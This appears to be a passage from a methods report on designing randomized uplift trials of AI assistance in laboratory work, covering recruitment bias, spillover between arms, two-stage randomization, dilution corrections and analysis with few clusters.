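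Making laboratories wait for access carries its own risks. Laboratories that know AI is coming may put off their hardest work, much as METR's developers held tasks back. Methods can spread from early laboratories to later ones, and towards the end few laboratories are still without AI for comparison. The model may also change during the study. Another practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. If all the AI users in an ordinary two-arm trial get the update at the same time, the arms are still comparable. With staggered access, the early laboratories would have spent longer with the old version than the late ones, so differences between them could come from the change in the model.

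### Recruiting after assignment

In a cluster trial, researchers may be tempted to assign laboratories first and then recruit volunteers in each. By then, people may know whether their laboratory will have AI, and that knowledge can affect who volunteers. Individually randomized trials usually avoid this problem because researchers normally enroll people before assigning them to arms.

Suppose half of the eligible people are confident in laboratory work. Without AI, 30% of the confident people and 10% of the others would succeed, and AI raises both rates by 20 percentage points. If volunteers in both arms are typical of the eligible people, the success rates are 40% with AI and 20% without it. Now suppose the AI arm's volunteers remain typical, but less confident people mostly stay away from laboratories without AI, so 80% of the volunteers there are confident. The control arm's success rate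 rises to 26%, and the measured effect falls to 14 points, even though nobody has shared anything or broken a rule. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not help, because the arms would still have different proportions of confident people.

The bias can also inflate the effect. Supervisors in AI laboratories might put forward their best people because they see the study as a chance to learn a new tool.

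METR's experience suggests that AI studies do face this danger. Developers turned down its second trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. They all faced the same prospect, so the refusals changed which developers the results applied to but did not make the arms differ. If researchers recruited after assigning laboratories, only people in the control laboratories would have that reason to refuse.

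The remedy is to sign people up and test their skills before randomizing. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting baseline data before anyone learns their assignment, including people's experience with AI and their performance on a similar task. If new people must join later, someone who does not know the laboratory's arm should select them. Researchers should also ask each laboratory to commit to either arm in advance, because in the running example, losing one laboratory that withdraws after learning it will not have AI would reduce the sample by a tenth. The guidelines suggest offering the control arm AI access after the study, mainly for ethical reasons, but this should also make laboratories more willing to accept assignment to that arm.

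### A separate room for each arm

Researchers who cannot recruit more sites may put the two arms in different rooms, as the novice biology trial did. Participants with AI can then talk freely during working hours without control participants overhearing them or seeing their screens. Help could still spread if people from the two arms meet at lunch.

The drawback of giving each arm its own room is that anything that happens in a room affects only one arm. If an incubator fails in the control room, the control arm does worse and AI looks more useful. A more patient instructor in the control room has the opposite effect. The room and the arm are confounded, because no control participants work in the AI room and no AI users work in the control room. Randomly assigning participants to rooms does not help, since it balances the people but not what happens to them afterwards.

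Even small differences between rooms matter. If rooms account for only 2% of the variation in scores, two rooms will typically differ by 0.20 standard deviations even without AI. That is larger than the standard error of 0.163 that the researchers would calculate for 150 independent people. Recruiting more people would reduce the standard error but not the difference between rooms, and with one room per arm, the researchers can't estimate that difference from the results.

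Rotating the arms between rooms does not control for anything that moves with the group, such as its instructor or a bad habit that spreads among people who always work together. Researchers can also rotate the instructors, but not the groups.

Using more and smaller rooms is a better solution. With eight rooms of about 19 people, four per arm, researchers could see how much rooms in the same arm differ. The minimum detectable effect would be about 0.64 if rooms accounted for 2% of the variation. If there is only one room, the arms can use it at different times, which the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also proposed. Researchers should then assign sessions to arms at random, because if the AI arm always worked in the morning, the time of day would replace the room as the confounder.

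### Matching the unit to the interference

*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to match the unit of randomization to the way participants affect each other. If teammates share with each other, researchers should randomize whole teams. The advice appears in the paper's discussion of internal validity and in its list of threats, but not among its 33 numbered guidelines.

The paper's list of threats includes a trial that assigns teammates individually although they talk to each other. According to the paper, the analysis would then underestimate the standard errors and make the result look too precise. But this problem arises when researchers assign whole teams and then analyse individuals. When they assign teammates individually, the greater danger is dilution. The paper's advice is sound for this case, but mainly because it reduces bias.

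Matching the unit of randomization to the interference also works for METR's developer trial. What a developer learns on one task affects their work on the next, so the trial should randomize developers rather than tasks, as METR's latest pilot does. But METR reconsidered its design because developers avoided working without AI, a problem unrelated to interference that this approach would not have revealed.

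Matching the unit of randomization to how people share can leave a trial with too few units. If people share only within a room, the matching unit is the room, but a trial with two rooms has one unit in each arm and no valid test. A designer therefore also has to check the number of units. Another approach is to change who can share with whom so that a smaller unit is safe, for example by recruiting only one team per laboratory.

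The running example is harder because people share a lot within teams and probably less between them. Randomizing at the widest level of sharing would mean assigning whole laboratories, of which there are only ten. Assigning teams gives more statistical power unless more than about 27% of the benefit leaks from one team to another, but leakage that large would also make the trial underestimate the effect by more than a quarter. If the researchers can recruit 50 laboratories, they can avoid the choice by taking one team from each. If they are limited to ten, they should assign teams only when they have good reason to think that little help passes between them. Otherwise, they should assign laboratories and accept that the trial can detect only large effects.

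## Limiting and measuring spillover

Assigning whole teams keeps teammates in the same arm, but people on different teams can still share information when they talk at lunch or message each other at home. Researchers can reduce this sharing through how they recruit, supervise and pay participants. They should also record the sharing that still happens, so they can estimate how much it affected the result.

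The table lists safeguards in the order researchers would use them. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who proposed dispersed recruitment, staggered schedules, restricted devices, incentives to follow the rules and an amnesty after the study. The interviews did not measure how well any of these work.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost to realism |
|---|---|---|---|
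| Asking whom participants know | Friends landing in different arms | Friendships that form during the study | Small, unless researchers exclude people with friends in the study |
| Recruiting from dispersed places | Everyday contact between arms | Online contact, and meetings at a shared study site | People work without their usual colleagues |
| Separate rooms or schedules | Overhearing, and looking at screens | Contact outside study hours | Real laboratories let people mix |
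| Restricted devices, messaging and files | Forwarding answers | Speech, memory and private phones | People lose their usual tools |
| Pay for reaching a fixed standard | A financial reason to sabotage others | Help between friends | Real groups may compete or split rewards |
| Amnesty after the study | Nothing, but it reveals some sharing | Sharing that people forget or still hide | None, if announced only at the end |

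### Before the study

Researchers should ask participants whom they know before assigning anyone to an arm, because a control participant who is already getting help from a friend may not want to name that friend. Showing everyone a list of participants could introduce people who would otherwise not have met. It is safer to ask about workplaces, courses and group chats and to match the answers privately.

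Researchers can then assign friends to the same arm as a single unit. This works for pairs and small groups, but acquaintances form chains. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, all three have to be in the same arm. If 150 people knew two others each on average, and the ties were random, about 80% would belong to one connected group. Real friends tend to have friends in common, so the groups would probably be smaller. Even so, researchers may have to keep only close friends together and record the weaker ties.

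Dispersed recruitment makes such ties rarer, but it is not always practical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that recruited all its novices from the laboratory's employees. Coworkers may meet outside the study. The researchers did record how participants interacted with one another, the AI system and the equipment.

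### During the study

Separate rooms stop control participants from overhearing AI users, although the room itself can affect results, as discussed in the previous section. Staggered schedules let the arms use the same room at different times, but people in a later session can learn about the task from those in an earlier one. For example, if the AI arm works in the morning and meets the control arm at the door, AI users can pass on help just before the control arm starts. A gap between sessions reduces this risk, as does giving each session a different version of the task.

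The novice biology trial also restricted devices. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants worked on study-provided Chromebooks, which they could use only during study hours. For the control arm, the researchers blocked chatbots on the device and the network. These blocks could not stop control participants from consulting a chatbot at home or asking a friend in the other arm.

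The same devices can limit spillover if each arm has its own message channel and shared folder, with outside sharing turned off. Teammates in the same arm can then exchange files freely, as members of a real group would. Banning all messaging would make the teamwork artificial without protecting the comparison between arms any better.

Pay can also affect spillover. A bonus for a whole laboratory gives AI users a reason to help control teams, while a prize for the best result gives them a reason to withhold help or spoil other people's work. Paying each person for reaching a fixed standard avoids both incentives, but a control participant can still earn more by getting help. Several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted incentives for following the rules, not just monitoring. Researchers could pay a separate bonus for compliance, though some participants would then hide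 violations instead of avoiding them.

These restrictions are easiest to justify in short studies, because they change how people work much more over eight weeks than in an afternoon.

### After the study

An amnesty lets participants admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. Researchers should announce it only after the tasks are over, since people who expect forgiveness may be more willing to cheat. Researchers should also ask all participants about contact across arms, including contact that broke no rule, such as a conversation about the task at lunch.

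Asking both arms gives a rough check on honesty. Suppose AI users report 20 occasions on which they helped a control participant, control participants report 15, and 10 occasions appear on both lists. Control participants therefore reported half of the AI users' 20 occasions. If they also reported half of all occasions, there were about 30 in total, compared with 25 on the combined lists. The estimate is too low if the people most worried about punishment stayed silent in both arms.

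### Keeping records of contact

A useful record of sharing includes who gave help, who received it, when, and what it was about. An entry such as "We talked about the experiment" is too vague, because it could describe a complaint about the schedule or the correction of a mistake that would have ruined the protocol. Researchers can combine message logs, file histories and short weekly questionnaires with the ties participants reported at the start. They should also keep the AI users' conversations with the model to check whether and when the model gave a piece of advice.

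Researchers can also search submitted work for matching text. A match between an AI user and a control participant may mean that one shared work with the other. But the control participant may have secretly asked the same chatbot, or both may have copied the same website. Matches between two AI users are even harder to interpret, because a model tends to give similar answers to similar questions.

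A matching passage is stronger evidence of sharing when pairs who did not share rarely match. Suppose 10% of pairs share and 60% of those pairs submit a matching passage. If 30% of the other pairs also match because they used the same model, only 18% of the matching pairs shared. If only 1% of the other pairs match, 87% of the matching pairs shared.

To estimate how common chance matches are, researchers can give the model the task many times and ignore passages that it often produces. They can also compare pairs of participants who could have met with pairs from distant laboratories. If 12% of the pairs who could have met match and 5% of the distant pairs do, the extra 7 percentage points may reflect sharing, although people in the same laboratory also have the same training. A text search misses advice that was spoken or reworded, so it is better for identifying cases to ask about than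 for measuring how much help spread.

### Two-stage randomization

Two-stage randomization can measure how much sharing changed participants' results, whereas records can only show that sharing happened. Researchers randomly assign each cluster a proportion of members to receive AI, then randomly choose those members. Control participants in different clusters have different numbers of AI users around them by chance, so a difference in their results is evidence of spillover.

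In the running example, the researchers could give AI to nobody in 20 teams, to one member of each of another 20, and to all three members of the remaining 10. They would see the following results if the success rates exactly matched the invented ones used earlier to define the effects.

| AI users on the team | Teams | Successes among members with AI | Successes among members without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
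| None | 20 | – | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| One | 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All three | 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) | – |

The researchers would recover the direct effect of 15 points (40 − 25) and the indirect effect of 5 points (25 − 20). They would also find that AI users do 10 points better when both teammates have AI than when neither does.

However, 50 teams are far too few to measure the indirect effect. The 95% confidence interval around the 5-point estimate would run from about −16 to 26. To find the number of teams needed, start with the variance of each team's success rate, using the ICC of 0.3. It is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.6 / 3 = 0.085 for three people on a team without AI, and 0.25 × 0.75 × 1.3 / 2 = 0.122 for the two people without AI on a mixed team. For 80% power at the 5% level, each condition needs

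2.80² × (0.085 + 0.122) / 0.05² ≈ 650 teams.

That makes 1,300 teams, or 3,900 people. The same method gives the other figures in this table, which assumes equal numbers of teams in the conditions being compared.

| Effect | True size | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access compared with none | 30 points | About 40 |
| One AI user compared with people on teams without AI | 20 points | About 130 |
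| One AI user compared with her own teammates | 15 points | About 80 |
| Extra gain for AI users when teammates also have AI | 10 points | About 590 |
| Spillover to teammates without AI | 5 points | About 1,300 |

Estimating the direct effect takes fewer teams than estimating the total effect, even though the total effect is larger. The direct estimate compares people on the same team, which cancels out much of the difference between good and bad teams.

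Real trials face the same difficulty. Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, describe an Indian trial that offered health insurance to 90%, 70% or 50% of eligible households in each of 436 villages. For hospital visits measured at the end of the study, they calculated that a future trial would need 400 villages to detect a direct effect of 5 percentage points and 857 to detect a spillover effect of the same size. For visits measured midway, the numbers rose to 803 and 2,230 because households in the same village were much more alike on that outcome (an ICC of 0.42 instead of 0.11). Detecting spillover would take more villages partly because the trial had put only a small part of its sample into one of the three conditions.

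Varying the share of AI users between laboratories helps reveal spillover, but *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows that it also reduces power for the average effect. Suppose there is no spillover, and researchers give AI to 20% of people in half the laboratories and 80% in the rest. According to a formula from Jiang and colleagues, the variance of the estimated average effect is then 56% higher than if half the people in every laboratory had been given AI.

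Researchers could measure sharing between teams by varying the number of AI teams in each laboratory. If five of the ten laboratories had one AI team each and the other five had four each, the trial could reliably detect spillover onto control teams only if it were at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Almost all plausible spillover is smaller than that. An uplift study of ordinary size should therefore focus on preventing spillover and leave measuring it to large workplace trials with harmless tasks, although help may spread differently there.

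### Estimating effects by exposure

Randomizing individuals can also produce different levels of exposure, without two-stage randomization. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that researchers can estimate spillover effects this way as long as every assignment had some chance of occurring. If they give AI to 75 of the 150 participants at random, about 18 control participants will have no teammate with AI, 38 will have one and 19 will have two. Two-stage randomization lets researchers choose these numbers instead of leaving them to chance.

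Whichever design they use, researchers group participants by exposure and compare the groups' average outcomes. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) uses three exposure levels in a simulation with 300 people in 20 clusters. One person in each of ten randomly chosen clusters gets the treatment and is labeled "treated". The other people in those clusters are labeled "spillover", and everyone in the remaining ten clusters is labeled "pure control".

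A simple average is misleading if some people were more likely than others to get a certain exposure. When each person has a 50% chance of AI, a control participant in a pair has a 1 in 2 chance of having no AI teammate, but on a team of five the chance is only 1 in 16. The control participants with no exposure would then come mostly from pairs, which may do worse than larger teams for other reasons. Aronow and Samii's method corrects this by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure they got, so these participants get a weight of 2 in pairs and 16 in teams of five. A few people with large weights can dominate the estimate, which makes it imprecise.

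As with any exposure mapping, omitting a spillover route biases the comparison. If help also spreads from mixed teams to teams without AI and raises their success rate from 20% to 22%, the measured indirect effect falls from 5 points to 3.

Counting AI users also assumes that it doesn't matter which members they are. Random assignment within teams makes the average effects meaningful even if this assumption is false, because each member is equally likely to be the AI user. But Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers cannot calculate a valid margin of error without it or a similar one.

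The definition of exposure must also use only the random assignment and ties from before the study. Counting control participants as exposed because they asked an AI user for help could make AI help look harmful even if it was useful, because people who ask are often stuck and may do worse than the others despite the help.

### Testing for any spillover

A permutation test measures how unusual the observed result is among all the assignments that researchers could have drawn. Applying one to spillover is tricky because AI may affect its users even without spillover. If researchers hypothetically move a participant from the AI arm to the control arm, they don't know what that participant would have scored there.

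Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015) solve this in *Exact P-values for Network Interference* by selecting some "focal" participants without looking at assignments or results. The test uses only these participants' scores, and it keeps their assignments fixed while reshuffling everyone else's. If there is no spillover, each focal participant would have had the same score under every reshuffle, so the observed scores are all the test needs.

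For example, suppose researchers study six pairs in which only one partner is eligible for AI, and give it to three of the six eligible partners at random. The focal participants are the six ineligible partners. The three whose partners have AI score 70, 60 and 55, and the other three score 50, 45 and 40, so the averages differ by 16.7 points. There are 20 ways to choose three eligible partners out of six, and only the actual choice gives a difference that large in favour of participants whose partners have AI. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

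In larger studies, some focal participants have AI themselves. Athey and colleagues recommend subtracting the average score of focal participants in the same arm from each focal participant's score, which removes noise caused by their own access. They warn against the simpler approach of reshuffling everybody, which assumes AI has no effect on its own users. If AI does affect them, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate can have a real rate of about 20%.

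The test cannot detect sharing between teammates if researchers assign whole teams to arms, because fixing one member's arm also fixes the others'. Researchers can still use it to detect sharing between teams by fixing some teams' arms and reshuffling the rest. They can also use it to check whether they recorded enough kinds of ties. For instance, they can test whether eating lunch with AI users affects a participant's outcomes, while allowing for any effect of teammates.

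A non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing spread. In the two-stage example with 50 teams, a standard test would detect the 5-point spillover only about 8% of the time. Researchers who find no significant spillover and then report the ordinary difference between arms would usually be ignoring a real bias.

Choosing the analysis based on the result of a spillover test can also distort the error rate of the next test, as Yanagi (2026) explains in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*. Yanagi keeps the false-positive rate correct by comparing the observed result only with assignments that would have led to the same choice of analysis. But after a non-significant spillover test, the standard version of this procedure assumes there is no spillover, so it does not correct for dilution from spillover that the test missed. It is simpler to choose in advance an analysis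 that allows for spillover and use it whatever the test result.

### Why dropping people who shared can backfire

Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed removing people who break the rules, and using an amnesty to identify which data to exclude. These exclusions can bias the comparison, because people who share across arms are rarely typical of their own arm.

In the previous section's example, 30% of confident people and 10% of less confident people succeed without AI, and AI adds 20 percentage points for everyone. Each arm now has 100 people, half of them confident, and 25 confident AI users each help one less confident control participant, who gains the full 20 points. All of them admit it afterwards.

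| Participants dropped | AI arm | Control arm | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Control participants who received help | 40% | 23.3% | 16.7 points |
| Those participants and the AI users who helped them | 36.7% | 23.3% | 13.3 points |

Dropping the control participants who got help removes only a third of the bias, because the remaining control participants are more confident than the arm as a whole. Dropping the helpers as well makes the estimate less accurate than keeping everyone. If confident control participants had received the help instead, dropping only them would have produced an estimated gain of 23.3 points, which is too high. Researchers seldom know which kind of person shared, so they can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

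*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep all participants in their assigned arms. It allows exclusions that researchers planned in advance, if they also report the results without those exclusions. Planning an exclusion in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever result they prefer, but it would not remove the bias in this example. A safer rule is to exclude people based only on information from before assignment, for example by leaving out everyone who already knew another participant. Both arms then lose the same kinds of people on average, although the result no longer applies to such people.

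### Recalculating uplift under dilution

Keeping all participants in the analysis preserves a fair comparison, but spillover still dilutes the measured gain. Researchers can show how much this matters by dividing the measured gain by 1 − s for several values of s, the fraction of the true gain lost to dilution.

The next table does this for a trial with 75 independent people per arm, in which 40% of the AI arm and 25% of the control arm succeeded.

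| Assumed dilution | Control success rate without leaked help | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 15 points | 0 to 30 |
| 10% | 23.3% | 16.7 points | 0 to 33 |
| 25% | 20% | 20 points | 0 to 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 30 points | 0 to 60 |

If a developer strengthens its safeguards when uplift reaches 18 points, dilution above 1 − 15/18, or about 17%, would change its decision. The developer can then judge whether that much dilution is plausible. Suppose 10% of control participants report getting help, and nobody gains more from second-hand help than an average AI user gains from the model. The reported sharing then accounts for a dilution of at most 10%, and unreported sharing would have to account for the rest of the 17%. Dilution in this example also cannot exceed 62.5%, because the control arm's success rate without help would then have to be negative.

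The intervals widen because the calculation also divides their limits by 1 − s. It treats each value of s as known, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about s. The result's statistical significance is the same in every row.

When a trial finds little uplift, the upper limit of the interval matters more than the estimate. Suppose an effect of 18 points would be dangerous. A trial that finds a gain of 2 points, with an interval from −10 to 14, seems to rule that out. But if spillover diluted the effect by 25%, correcting for it leaves the estimate below 3 points and raises the upper limit to about 19, so the trial no longer rules out a dangerous effect.

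If AI users may have crowded control participants out of shared equipment, the table should also include a negative dilution value. A dilution of −25% means the control arm lost a quarter as much as AI users gained, so the 15-point result would correspond to a true effect of 12 points.

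## Assigning and analysing a small number of clusters

If help passes between teams in the same laboratory, the experiment in the running example has to assign whole laboratories, and it has only ten. Most of the strong laboratories could then easily end up in one arm by chance. With so few laboratories, standard statistical software can also greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

### Assigning ten laboratories

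Suppose the trainees in four of the ten laboratories have much more bench experience than the rest. There are 252 ways to choose which five laboratories get AI. Of these, 120 put two experienced laboratories in each arm, 120 split them three to one, and 12 put all four in the same arm. Simple randomization therefore leaves the arms uneven more than half the time. If experienced laboratories score 8 points higher on a 100-point task, a three-to-one split shifts the difference between arms by 3.2 points, and a four-to-none split shifts it by 6.4.

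These shifts cancel out over all 252 draws, but a developer runs the trial only once. *Simple compared to covariate-constrained randomization methods in balancing baseline characteristics* warns of a moderate to high chance of imbalance with fewer than about 20 units. It cites a review of 300 cluster trials, half of which had fewer than 21 clusters.

The simplest way to rule out lopsided assignments in advance is stratification, which means sorting the laboratories into groups and randomizing within each. Here researchers would give AI to two of the four experienced laboratories and three of the other six, which leaves the 120 even assignments. Stratification stops working once there are several characteristics to balance. *Mind the gap* (Kristunas, Grayling and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial in ten emergency departments with three yes-or-no characteristics. These define eight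 groups, and only two contain more than one department, so stratifying would balance almost nothing.

In a matched-pair design, researchers pair the most similar laboratories and randomize within each pair. With ten laboratories, the analysis then uses five differences instead of ten averages, which raises the threshold for statistical significance. Matching therefore improves power only if the outcomes of paired laboratories have a correlation above about 0.26. Kristunas and colleagues cite evidence that matching beats stratification only when the matching is strong and there are more than ten clusters per arm. Losing a laboratory also does more harm in a matched design, because its partner no longer has a comparison.

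When one laboratory in a matched pair gets AI, the other does not, so their assignments are not independent. Researchers often ignore this by fitting a regression with a separate term for each pair and calculating standard errors as if each laboratory had been assigned independently. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, show that this analysis can halve the estimated variance, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 16.5%. Treating each pair as the cluster corrects this. When they applied this correction to 372 published regressions from paired experiments, the number of significant effects fell from 162 to 109.

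A weaker form of the error affects small strata. In simulations by de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, the false positive rate was 8.0% with strata of five units. If researchers in the running example randomized the five teams within each laboratory, the strata would be this size, and the researchers should cluster the standard errors by laboratory even though they assigned treatment by team.

### Constrained randomization

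Constrained randomization can balance several characteristics at once. Researchers list every possible assignment and score each by how much the arms would differ on the chosen characteristics. They keep the well-balanced ones and draw one at random. *Study protocol for a cluster randomized trial* describes a drug-prevention trial in which researchers used this method to narrow 184,756 possible assignments of 20 school-based clusters to 1,226.

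With few clusters, the list of acceptable assignments can become too short. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials* gives an example with four clusters whose baseline scores are 25, 50, 60 and 75. Of the six possible assignments, two leave a gap of 30 points between the arms' mean baseline scores, two leave 20 and two leave 5. The best two both put 25 with 75 and 50 with 60, so keeping only those means that chance decides only which pair goes to which arm. For ten laboratories, the best 10% of assignments would number about 25. Researchers should check that list for pairs of laboratories that always or never share an arm.

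The analysis must also adjust for every characteristic used in the constraint, or its false-positive rate will be wrong. Ten laboratories in two arms leave 8 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about how much laboratories vary. Each laboratory-level characteristic in the analysis uses up one. Adjusting for four would leave 4, and a difference would have to exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 2.31 to be significant. Adjustment is worthwhile for characteristics that strongly predict the outcome, but Kristunas and colleagues found that adjusting for weak predictors could reduce power by up to 20 percentage points.

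In their emergency-department example, constraining the assignment to the best-balanced 10% of possible allocations raised power by 3 percentage points over the average simple randomization and by 6 over the worst-balanced 10%. The gain is modest, so for ten laboratories it seems best to balance only one or two strong predictors, such as performance on a similar task before the trial.

### Comparing laboratory averages

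The simplest sound analysis calculates the average outcome in each cluster, here a laboratory, then compares those averages with an ordinary statistical test. Billot, Copas and colleagues (2024) describe this two-step method in *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* Here are invented averages for ten laboratories of 15 people each, with the laboratories assigned by simple randomization.

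| Arm | Laboratory averages | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 62, 60, 57, 54, 52 | 57 |
| No AI | 55, 53, 50, 50, 47 | 51 |

The estimated uplift is 57 − 51 = 6 points. To judge how precise that is, researchers measure how far laboratories in the same arm differ from each other. In the AI arm, the distances from the average are 5, 3, 0, −3 and −5, and their squares add up to 68. In the control arm, the squares add up to 38. Dividing the total by the 8 degrees of freedom gives the variance of a laboratory average:

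(68 + 38) / 8 = 13.25

The standard error of the difference between two averages of five laboratories is then

√[13.25 × (1/5 + 1/5)] = 2.30

The difference is 6 / 2.30 = 2.61 standard errors. For a t-distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval is 6 ± 2.31 × 2.30, or 0.7 to 11.3 points.

This calculation uses the 150 individual scores only through the ten averages, so it can't treat the 150 people as independent units. That error can change a trial's conclusion. For a trial in 38 hospitals, Billot and colleagues report that an analysis allowing for clustering gave a p-value of 0.56, while a simple test on its 22,473 patients would have given one below 0.001.

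Researchers can still adjust for individual characteristics. They first predict each person's score from data such as a pre-test, without using the arm or the laboratory. They then average the prediction errors in each laboratory and compare those averages between arms.

If laboratories differ in size, weighting them equally estimates the cluster-average effect. An analyst could weight them by number of participants to estimate the participant-average effect, but the usual test then becomes unreliable. *Cluster randomised trials with a small number of clusters* (Leyrat, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which the size-weighted analysis, unlike the unweighted one, gave too many false positives in some scenarios with 10 to 20 clusters.

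### Rare successes in small laboratories

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers can compare the laboratories' success rates in the same way. Many prefer odds ratios, but a laboratory with no successes has odds of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every laboratory's counts.

Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, tested this fix in simulations. With about ten people per cluster and a 10% success rate in the control arm, it biased the estimated effect towards zero by about half of the estimate's standard deviation. They considered such trials unlikely in practice, but misuse studies could easily look like this. At a 5% success rate, a laboratory of 15 people has a 46% chance of having no successes even if its members succeed or fail independently. Bias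 towards zero is also dangerous in these studies because it understates how much the AI helps people cause harm.

Subtracting the average success rates avoids the problem, since a rate of zero needs no adjustment. It also gives the result in percentage points, which are easier to compare with a safety threshold than an odds ratio.

### Models of individual scores

Most researchers analyse individual scores instead of cluster averages, because this makes it easier to adjust for individual characteristics and can give more power when clusters differ in size. A mixed model treats each score as the sum of an arm average, a shift shared by everyone in the laboratory and a personal deviation. The software estimates how much the shared shifts vary between laboratories and uses that estimate to calculate the standard error of the uplift.

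Generalized estimating equations (GEEs) start from a working assumption about how similar people in the same laboratory are. They then calculate the standard error from how far each laboratory's results fall from the model's predictions, so with many clusters the standard error is correct even if the assumption is wrong. Cluster-robust standard errors apply the same calculation to an ordinary regression.

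With few clusters, the plain versions of these methods understate uncertainty. They compare the result with a normal distribution instead of the t-distribution that a small number of units requires. The robust standard error is also too small on average. It is calculated from the laboratories' distances to their arm's average, and because that average is computed from the same laboratories, they lie closer to it than to the true average. With five laboratories per arm, this understates the variance by a fifth.

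In the example above, the plain robust standard error is 2.06 instead of 2.30. The 6-point difference then looks like 2.91 standard errors, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.004 instead of 0.031. The uncorrected analysis would pass even the 0.005 threshold proposed for novel claims about AI.

### What the corrections do

The simplest correction for a mixed model replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus two. The Satterthwaite method instead estimates the degrees of freedom from the uncertainty in the standard error, which accommodates clusters of different sizes. The Kenward–Roger method does the same, but first enlarges the standard error to account for uncertainty in the estimated variances.

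Bias-reduced standard errors correct the robust calculation by enlarging each cluster's distance from the average, with larger increases for clusters that influenced the average more. For the ten laboratories, Kauermann and Carroll's version multiplies the variance by 5/4 and restores the standard error to 2.30. Researchers still need to use a t-distribution.

The wild cluster bootstrap simulates how the test statistic would be distributed if AI had no effect. Researchers fit a model that assumes no effect and record each person's residual, the difference between their actual and predicted scores. For each laboratory, they randomly keep all the residuals or reverse all their signs, with equal probability. They add the residuals back to the predictions, recalculate the test statistic and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as extreme as the real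 one.

This method is popular for small trials, but *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one mathematical analysis of it with a small, fixed number of clusters. According to that analysis, the method appears to require clusters that are similar in rather restrictive ways. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that it can also fail with many clusters if a few are extreme enough to dominate the total. Ten laboratories of equal size may be similar enough, but one unusually large or specialized laboratory would be a reason to avoid the method.

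### Error rates in simulations

Researchers test these methods by simulating thousands of trials in which the treatment does nothing and counting how often each method finds a significant effect. A sound test at the 5% level should find one about 5% of the time. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, simulated trials with 10 to 100 clusters. The other studies in the table appear above.

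| Study | Clusters | Analysis | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* | 6 | Mixed model, uncorrected | 8.4–8.6% |
| | 6 | GEE, uncorrected | 18.5% |
| | 6 | Cluster averages, or either model corrected | Below 5.2% |
| | 70 | Either model, uncorrected | 5.5–6.0% |
| Leyrat and colleagues | 4–8 | GEE, uncorrected | Above 30% in some scenarios |
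| | 4–8 | Mixed model, Kenward–Roger | Below 2% in some scenarios |
| Nugent and Kleinman | 10–100 | Cluster averages | Close to 5% throughout |
| Thompson and colleagues | 8–30 | Cluster averages, success or failure | Above 6.4% in 1% of scenarios |

For clusters of equal size, the two errors described above imply the 18.5% for GEEs with six clusters and about 12% with ten. The result for 70 clusters suggests that even a trial with 50 teams should use a correction, though the correction matters much less with that many teams.

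A false-positive rate far below 5% is also a problem, because the test then misses more real effects. Leyrat and colleagues chose a true effect for which a standard formula predicts 80% power. With 4 to 8 clusters, the comparisons of cluster averages that kept false positives at 5% had only 10% to 65% power. The shortfall comes partly from the tests and partly from planning with a formula that assumes many clusters.

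Nugent and Kleinman warn that a mixed-model procedure in the statistics package SAS may by default base the degrees of freedom on the number of participants instead of the number of clusters, which in the running example would give 148 instead of 8. They also found that the likelihood ratio test, another common option, gave too many false positives with as few as 20 clusters of 50 people, even when people in a cluster were only slightly alike.

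Suitable methods of analysis can disagree about whether an effect is significant. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion policies with 936 patients in six clusters. Every method estimated that the restrictive policy used 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient. The unsuitable methods gave p-values of 0.01 or less, while three suitable ones gave 0.04, 0.12 and 0.15. A researcher who chose among those three after seeing the results could choose whether to report a significant effect.

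For ten laboratories of similar size, unweighted averages are a good default. They performed well in all four studies, and a reviewer can check the calculation by hand. When cluster sizes vary and there are at least 20 clusters, a corrected mixed model may have more power. For success-or-failure outcomes, Thompson and colleagues recommend fitting the model by restricted pseudo-likelihood, with degrees of freedom based on the number of clusters.

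### Permutation tests and their limits

A t-test assumes that laboratory averages roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be verified from five numbers per arm. A permutation test doesn't require this assumption. If AI made no difference to any laboratory, the ten averages would have been the same under all 252 assignments, so researchers can calculate the difference between arms that each assignment would have produced.

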